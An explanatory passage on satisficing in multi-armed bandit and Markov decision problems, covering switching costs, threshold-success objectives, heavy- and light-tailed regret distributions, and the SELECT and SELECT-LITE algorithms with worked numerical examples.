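In all these problems except the one with budgets, a choice has no effect on later rounds. In a Markov decision process, the agent is in one of several states, and its action affects both the reward and the next state. A robot, for example, may have to give up some reward now to recharge its battery. The agent therefore needs a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are more than a million policies. The agent has to follow one for a while to learn its long-run average reward, because the early rewards depend on the starting state.

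Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2025), in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that accepts any policy whose average reward is above a given level. Here the level is reachable if at least one policy has an average reward above it. If so, their algorithms have regret relative to the level that is constant in T. In a proposal for further research, Ortner calls an achievable level an "Archimedean point", a fixed point from which the agent can judge a policy, and which an agent seeking the best policy lacks.

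## What the difference means for risk

Reverdy and colleagues recommend satisficing partly because it "allows for less risky decision making". Risk here can mean that exploring itself loses a lot of reward, that a single reward is far too low even though the arm's mean is high, or that in a rare unlucky run the agent stays on a bad arm for most of the horizon. A change that reduces one of these risks can increase another.

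### The cost of switching arms

Regret doesn't include the burden of switching arms. A factory that changes its process has to retool, for example, and a doctor who changes a patient's drug has to watch for new side effects. Reverdy and colleagues measured this burden by counting how often the agent switched arms. In 100 runs of the four-arm example, the δ-sufficing agent with δ = 0.05 switched about half as often as the standard UCL agent and collected only slightly less reward.

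The difference comes from the two indexes. If each arm's observed average equals its true mean, UCL pulls the three inferior arms 12 times in the first thousand rounds, and the δ-sufficing agent pulls them 6 times. Each visit to an inferior arm usually takes two switches, one there and one back. Over a million rounds, UCL's count rises to 32 while the δ-sufficing agent's stays at 6, so the reduction in pulls and switches would be larger in a longer run.

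Comparing rewards is less informative. Both agents collect nearly 4 units per round, so a loss of several dozen units is a small fraction of a total in the thousands. Adding 100 to every mean would make that fraction even smaller without changing any decisions.

One hundred runs are also too few to show the rare cases in which the δ-sufficing agent permanently stops choosing arm 4. Averaged over all runs, the resulting loss is only about 0.0015 units per round, but an agent stuck on arm 3 loses a quarter of its reward in every round. The four arms are also unusually easy to tell apart, since neighbouring means differ by a standard deviation. If arm 4 were only 0.1 better than arm 3, there would be about a 2% chance that its first reward was low enough to make the agent abandon it.

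Satisficing regret does not measure switching either, since an agent that alternates between two satisficing arms incurs none of this regret. If switching is undesirable, an agent that uses one of the 2017 algorithms that keep an eligible set should stay with its last arm as long as that arm remains eligible.

### When each reward has to be high enough

A high mean reward is enough only if good rewards can make up for bad ones. If a foraging animal had just one choice a day, choosing a poor patch would leave it without enough food that day.

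For such cases, Reverdy and colleagues set a level ℓ that each reward should reach. The value of an arm is then its chance of giving a reward of at least ℓ. For normal rewards with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, this chance is Φ(x_i), where

x_i = (μ_i − ℓ) / σ_i

Since Φ increases with x_i, ranking the arms by their chances is the same as ranking them by this score. One of the paper's simulations uses the level ℓ = 2:

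| Arm | Mean | Standard deviation | Score | Chance of a reward of at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2/3 | 75% |

Standard deviations of 1, 1, 1 and 3 produce the published scores, but the paper prints them as 1, 1, 3 and 4. The printed values would give arm 3 a score of 1/3 and arm 4 a score of 1/2, so arm 4 would have both the highest mean and the highest chance.

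Arm 4 has the highest mean, but it misses the level in one round in four, compared with one in six for arm 3. An agent that maximizes its chance of reaching the level therefore passes over arm 4 and gives up one unit of average reward per round.

This rule can favor a variable arm over a steady one. If the level is 5, arm 3 reaches it in only 2% of rounds and arm 4 in 37%, because a variable arm has a better chance of a very high reward. The two arms are equally likely to reach a level of 2.5. The rule also ignores how far a reward falls short, so when the level is 2, a reward of 1.9 is as bad as a reward of −5.

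To learn the chances, the agent could record a 1 when a reward reaches the level and a 0 otherwise, then run any algorithm for rewards of 0 or 1. This works for every reward distribution but loses information. If the rewards are normal and the agent knows the standard deviations, it can instead subtract ℓ from each reward and divide by σ_i. The converted rewards are normal with mean x_i and variance 1, so the agent can use the algorithms for mean rewards. In the example, a converted reward from arm 4 gives about twice as much evidence as a 0 or 1 that arm 4 is worse than arm 3.

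In the simulation, the agent that maximised its chance of reaching the level reached it more often than the standard UCL agent, but also switched arms more. The scores of the two best arms differ by only a third of a standard deviation, so by the Lai–Robbins bound an efficient agent must pull arm 4 about 18 log T times, or about 124 times in a thousand rounds. A version with δ = 0.05 still reached the level often and switched far less, about as often as standard UCL.

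### A target for the chance of success

An agent that maximizes its chance of reaching the level is still looking for a best arm, as in Reverdy and Leonard's 2014 paper, so it has to explore forever. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* attributes the same kind of objective to a 2016 paper on threshold bandits by Abernethy, Amin and Zhu, and places both problems closer to the conventional bandit problem than to satisficing on the mean.

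The agent can instead accept any arm whose chance is at least some target. Retailers already have such targets. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* gives the example of service level, the probability that no product runs out, which is ideally 90% to 95%.

The 2017 paper derives a logarithmic lower bound for this objective when δ = 0 from the bound for mean rewards, so it is wrong for the same reason. If the agent knows the target and at least one arm exceeds it, exploration can end. This follows from the theorem for Simple-Sat, which Michel and colleagues state for mean rewards. The theorem applies here because a chance is the mean of a reward of 0 or 1.

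Suppose the target is 70%, which converts to a score threshold of 0.52. Arms 3 and 4 both exceed this threshold, so Simple-Sat makes at most about 28 pulls of arms 1 and 2 on average, at any horizon. It may settle on arm 4, with its 75% chance, without ever identifying arm 3 as better.

### How a few bad rewards can hide the best arm

Expected regret is an average over runs, and very different distributions can have the same average. If one run in a million loses a million units and the others lose nothing, the average loss is 1 unit. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) shows that algorithms that explore at the Lai–Robbins minimum rate are exposed to rare, very large losses.

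Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 in 80% of rounds, another does so in 50%, and both otherwise give 0. The agent uses KL-UCB, a relative of UCB1 that reaches the Lai–Robbins minimum. The better arm gives only zeros at first, while the other arm's average stays near 0.5. After n zeros, KL-UCB tries the better arm again at about round 2^n, because an arm with a 50% success rate would give n zeros in a row with probability 1/2^n. After about 20 zeros, the agent doesn't try the better arm again until around round one million.

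The better arm gives 20 zeros in a row with probability 0.2²⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion. For it to go unrecognized for T rounds, it must give about log T / log 2 zeros, which has a probability of about T^(−2.3). This probability is tiny for these two arms, but it shrinks only as a power of T because the number of zeros needed grows only like log T. If the worse arm gave a reward of 1 in 70% of rounds, the probability would be about T^(−1.3).

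The opposite mistake, overrating the worse arm, is far less likely to last, because further pulls of that arm correct it. For the mistake to last most of the run, the worse arm would have to give unusually high rewards over a number of pulls proportional to T, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with very large regret, the averages of the inferior arms are almost certainly close to their true means, so the best arm must have looked worse than it is.

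### Tails that fall like 1/x

Normal rewards have no lowest value, which makes the problem worse. Let Δ be the gap between the two best arms and suppose the variance is 1. If the best arm's rewards make its mean look d lower than the second-best mean, an efficient agent gives it only about 2 log T / d² pulls. The probability that this many rewards average so low is about

T^( −(1 + Δ/d)² )

With Δ = 1, this is T^(−4) for d = 1 and about T^(−1.2) for d = 10. The exponent approaches −1 as d grows, because a few extremely bad rewards have the same effect as many moderately bad ones.

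Fan and Glynn's main theorem covers every algorithm that reaches the Lai–Robbins minimum on all problems in a suitable family, such as normal rewards with a known variance. Let R be the regret in a single run, counted with the actual number of pulls of each arm. For losses x between a small power of T and a fixed fraction of T, the probability that R exceeds x is roughly 1/x, so doubling the loss only about halves its probability. The approximation is between the logarithms of the two quantities, so the actual probability can differ from 1/x by a large factor, but it falls at about that rate.

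The regret tail cannot be much heavier than this. If the average regret is of order log T, Markov's inequality limits the probability that regret exceeds a fixed fraction of T to order log T / T. Efficient algorithms come close to this limit.

These rare runs lose far more than typical ones. For the four-arm example, Fan and Glynn's formulas for typical behaviour over long horizons give a regret of about 51 units in a million rounds, with a standard deviation of about 12. A run in which arm 4 is hidden from the start can lose close to a million. Such runs also dominate the average squared regret, which grows at least roughly in proportion to T even though the average regret grows only like log T.

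The second-best arm determines how heavy the tail is. The third-best arm can take over only if both better arms look bad at once, which has a probability of about 1/x² for normal rewards.

*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extended the analysis to much wider families of rewards. For rewards that take finitely many values, its upper limit on the tail matches Fan and Glynn's lower limit exactly. Panda and Agrawal also found that the condition behind the 1/x tail fails for some common families, including the family of all rewards within a fixed range. In one of their examples, the best arm always gives a reward of exactly 1, so bad luck can't make it look worse than it is.

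The δ-sufficing agent has an even heavier tail. It switches less, but its chance of losing an amount proportional to T doesn't shrink as T grows, while UCL's tends to zero.

### The price of a lighter tail

An agent can lower the risk by exploring more. Fan and Glynn show that if it explores 1 + b times as much as the minimum, the probability that regret exceeds x falls at least as fast as about 1/x^(1+b). With twice the minimum exploration, a regret twice as large is about a quarter as likely. Expected regret still grows logarithmically, but with a larger constant.

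The extra exploration also protects the agent if its assumptions are wrong. Suppose an agent uses a version of UCB optimised for normal rewards, but the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one. The chance of a loss proportional to T can then shrink as slowly as T^(−1/4), and the expected regret grows at least roughly like T^(3/4). For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the chance is about 3% and the expected regret about 32,000 units.

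More exploration of this kind only changes the power of T at which the probability of a large loss falls. In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) call an algorithm light-tailed if, even on the worst problem, the probability of losing any fixed fraction of T is at most about exp(−T^β) for some β above 0, which falls faster than any power of T. They prove that no algorithm can be light-tailed if its expected regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every problem. This limit on regret growth is the Lai–Robbins condition. Algorithms with logarithmic regret on every problem meet it, so none of them is light-tailed.

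It is possible to combine a light tail with a worst-case expected regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Simchi-Levi and colleagues achieve this by replacing the usual bonus, σ√(η log T / n), with

σ · √(η · T · log T) / n

where n is the number of pulls of the arm and η is a constant. The new bonus is larger by a factor of √(T/n), which makes the agent explore much more at the start. The bonus then shrinks faster with further pulls, so the agent explores less later on.

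Suppose an agent alternates between two arms until their confidence intervals no longer overlap, then drops the worse one. With a gap of 1, a variance of 1, η = 4 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, it needs about 221 pulls of each arm with the usual bonus and about 14,900 with the new one. The new bonus therefore raises the loss in an ordinary run from about 221 units to about 14,900, but reduces the chance of a very rare run that loses hundreds of thousands. With the new bonus, the probability of losing a fixed fraction of T is at most of order exp(−c√T), where c is a constant. No algorithm with worst-case regret near √T can improve on this rate.

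*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) works out the full trade-off between an agent's expected regret and the tail of its regret distribution. The more expected regret the agent accepts, the lighter the tail can be. On a fixed problem, an agent that knows the horizon in advance can also achieve a lighter tail than one that doesn't.

### Why a known threshold avoids this trade-off

The trade-off exists because an agent can discover that a neglected arm is the best one only by pulling it, and an efficient agent makes only about log T such pulls over T rounds.

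An agent with a known, reachable threshold can tell from its current arm alone that it has to search again. Its satisficing regret grows large only if it overrates a bad arm for a long time or keeps missing the good arms while searching, and both become exponentially less likely the longer they last.

For finitely many arms and a best mean strictly above S, Simple-Sat therefore has a light tail as well as a constant mean. The light tail is again a deduction, since the theorem covers only the mean. In the four-arm example, a high average can lead the agent to pull arm 2 for the hundredth time only if that average is still at least 2.5 after about a hundred pulls. The probability that the average is that high then or later is at most about 1 in 400,000. For two hundred pulls, it is at most about 1 in 150 billion. With a tail of 1/x, doubling the number of pulls would only halve the probability.

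The random rounds end for a similar reason. They can last long only if the best arm's average stays below S after many pulls or the random choice repeatedly fails to select that arm. The probability of each falls exponentially. None of these limits depends on the horizon T.

If S is 3.5, so that only arm 4 is good enough, the same reasoning shows that Simple-Sat has a light tail in standard regret too. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Simchi-Levi and colleagues, because Simple-Sat does badly on other problems.

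### SELECT and its tail

SELECT works in stages of increasing length, and in each stage it tests a candidate drawn from the pulls of an ordinary bandit algorithm. Its expected satisficing regret is also constant, but this alone does not rule out a heavy tail.

*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* calls satisficing regret light-tailed if the probability of losing more than x is at most

Λ₁ · exp( −x^ζ / Λ₂ )

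for some ζ between 0 and 1. Λ₁ may grow with T like a power of T, and Λ₂ like a power of log T. The paper proves that SELECT can fail this test even if the algorithm it uses for the search has a light tail.

The example has two arms with means of 1 and 0, and a threshold of 0.5. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first arm always pays 1 and the second always pays 0, so there are no unlucky rewards. The bad luck comes from SELECT's own random draw. If the search pulls the bad arm just once among the 4^i pulls of stage i, that pull has a chance of 1/4^i of providing the candidate, and SELECT then pulls the bad arm another 4^i times. If this happens in every stage, the loss is proportional to T. Provided the search tries each arm at least once with a probability of at least 1/2 per stage, the probability of losing at least T/14 is at least

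¼ · exp( −2 · (log T)² )

For a thousand rounds, this is about 10⁻⁴². It shrinks faster than any power of T, unlike the 1/x tail that Fan and Glynn found for efficient algorithms. SELECT counts as heavy-tailed here only because the definition of a light tail requires an even faster decline. The formula is a lower bound, so the true probability may be higher.

### How SELECT-LITE changes the stages

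The paper's light-tailed version, SELECT-LITE, differs from SELECT in two ways. The first is that the stages grow more slowly in the long run. If the search algorithm has regret of order √T, the search and the fixed series of test pulls in stage i each last about i^(1/ζ − 1) pulls instead of 4^i, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses:

| Stage | SELECT | SELECT-LITE, ζ = 0.4 | SELECT-LITE, ζ = 0.1 |
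|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 512 |
| 3 | 64 | 6 | 19,683 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 12 | 1,953,125 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 32 | 1,000,000,000 |

The second change is a wider margin in the test that decides whether to keep the candidate. In SELECT, the probability that a bad candidate survives k further pulls has an upper bound that falls as a power of k. In SELECT-LITE, the bound falls at least as fast as exp(−c·k^ζ), where c is a constant.

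As with SELECT, each stage of SELECT-LITE after a certain point ends with probability at most 1/4, so the probability of going through k more stages is at most 1/4^k. The first k stages last k^(1/ζ) rounds in total, up to a constant factor. To lose x units while searching and testing, the agent therefore has to go through about x^ζ stages, which has probability at most about 4^(−x^ζ). In SELECT, a loss of x takes only about log x / log 4 stages, so the same reasoning gives a weaker bound of about 1/x.

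This argument also explains why SELECT-LITE can use a search algorithm with a heavy tail, such as UCB1 or Thompson sampling. With mean rewards between 0 and 1, a search of n rounds can lose at most n units.

### The guarantees of SELECT-LITE

If the best mean is strictly above S, the first theorem for SELECT-LITE limits the probability of a satisficing regret above x by a sum of two terms, each of the form

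exp( a − b · (x − x₀)^ζ )

for x above x₀, where a, b and x₀ depend on the problem and on ζ but not on x or T. A single light-tailed distribution therefore covers every horizon. The guarantees of Simchi-Levi and colleagues for standard regret, by contrast, get weaker as T increases.

The theorem's constants are too large for most practical uses. The theorem gives no useful limit below x₀, and with an exceeding gap of 0.5 and ζ = 0.1, x₀ is more than 100 million units even with the most favourable constants the theorem allows.

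According to the second theorem, SELECT-LITE's expected satisficing regret is still constant in T, but the constant is larger than SELECT's. For a search algorithm with regret of order √T, halving the exceeding gap h roughly doubles SELECT's constant, but multiplies SELECT-LITE's by about 2.6 for ζ = 0.1 and by about 15 for ζ = 0.4. A larger ζ makes the tail eventually fall faster but raises the expected regret.

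### Tests with four arms

The paper compared the two algorithms on the four arms from its first experiment, again with a threshold of 0.7. Both used Thompson sampling for the search. Over 10,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each, large losses were rarer with SELECT-LITE than with SELECT for both ζ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.4. In a separate test of 1,000 runs, SELECT-LITE's average satisficing regret levelled off slightly above SELECT's and was lower than ordinary Thompson sampling's.

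Large losses were rarest with ζ = 0.1, although the theorem guarantees a faster decline for ζ = 0.4. The stage lengths explain this. With ζ = 0.1, the search already has 512 pulls in the second stage, which is usually enough to find the good arm, and the search in the third stage would outlast the experiment. With ζ = 0.4, the agent goes through many short stages, and their losses add up.

The result for ζ = 0.1 is therefore not evidence for the mechanism in the theorem. This version's phases are longer than SELECT's from stage 2 to stage 19, and by stage 19 they last hundreds of billions of pulls. At any practical horizon, its advantage must come from longer early searches and the different test, not from slower growth. Ten thousand runs are also too few to tell much about losses with a probability well below 1 in 10,000, which a light tail is meant to prevent.

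### If no arm meets the threshold

SELECT-LITE gives up some performance when the threshold is unreachable. If its search algorithm has standard regret of order √T, SELECT-LITE has standard regret of order T^0.55 for ζ = 0.1 and T^0.7 for ζ = 0.4, up to logarithmic factors. In the four-arm test with S at 1.5, however, both versions had about the same standard regret as SELECT and slightly more than Thompson sampling.

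The light tail is no longer guaranteed in this case, because SELECT-LITE may spend a large share of the horizon running the search algorithm and so can have the same heavy tail. An appendix to the paper describes another algorithm for finitely many arms that has a light tail whether or not the threshold is reachable. If the threshold lies above every possible mean, the theorem of Simchi-Levi and colleagues applies in full to this second algorithm, so its standard regret must grow at least as fast as some power of T on some problems.
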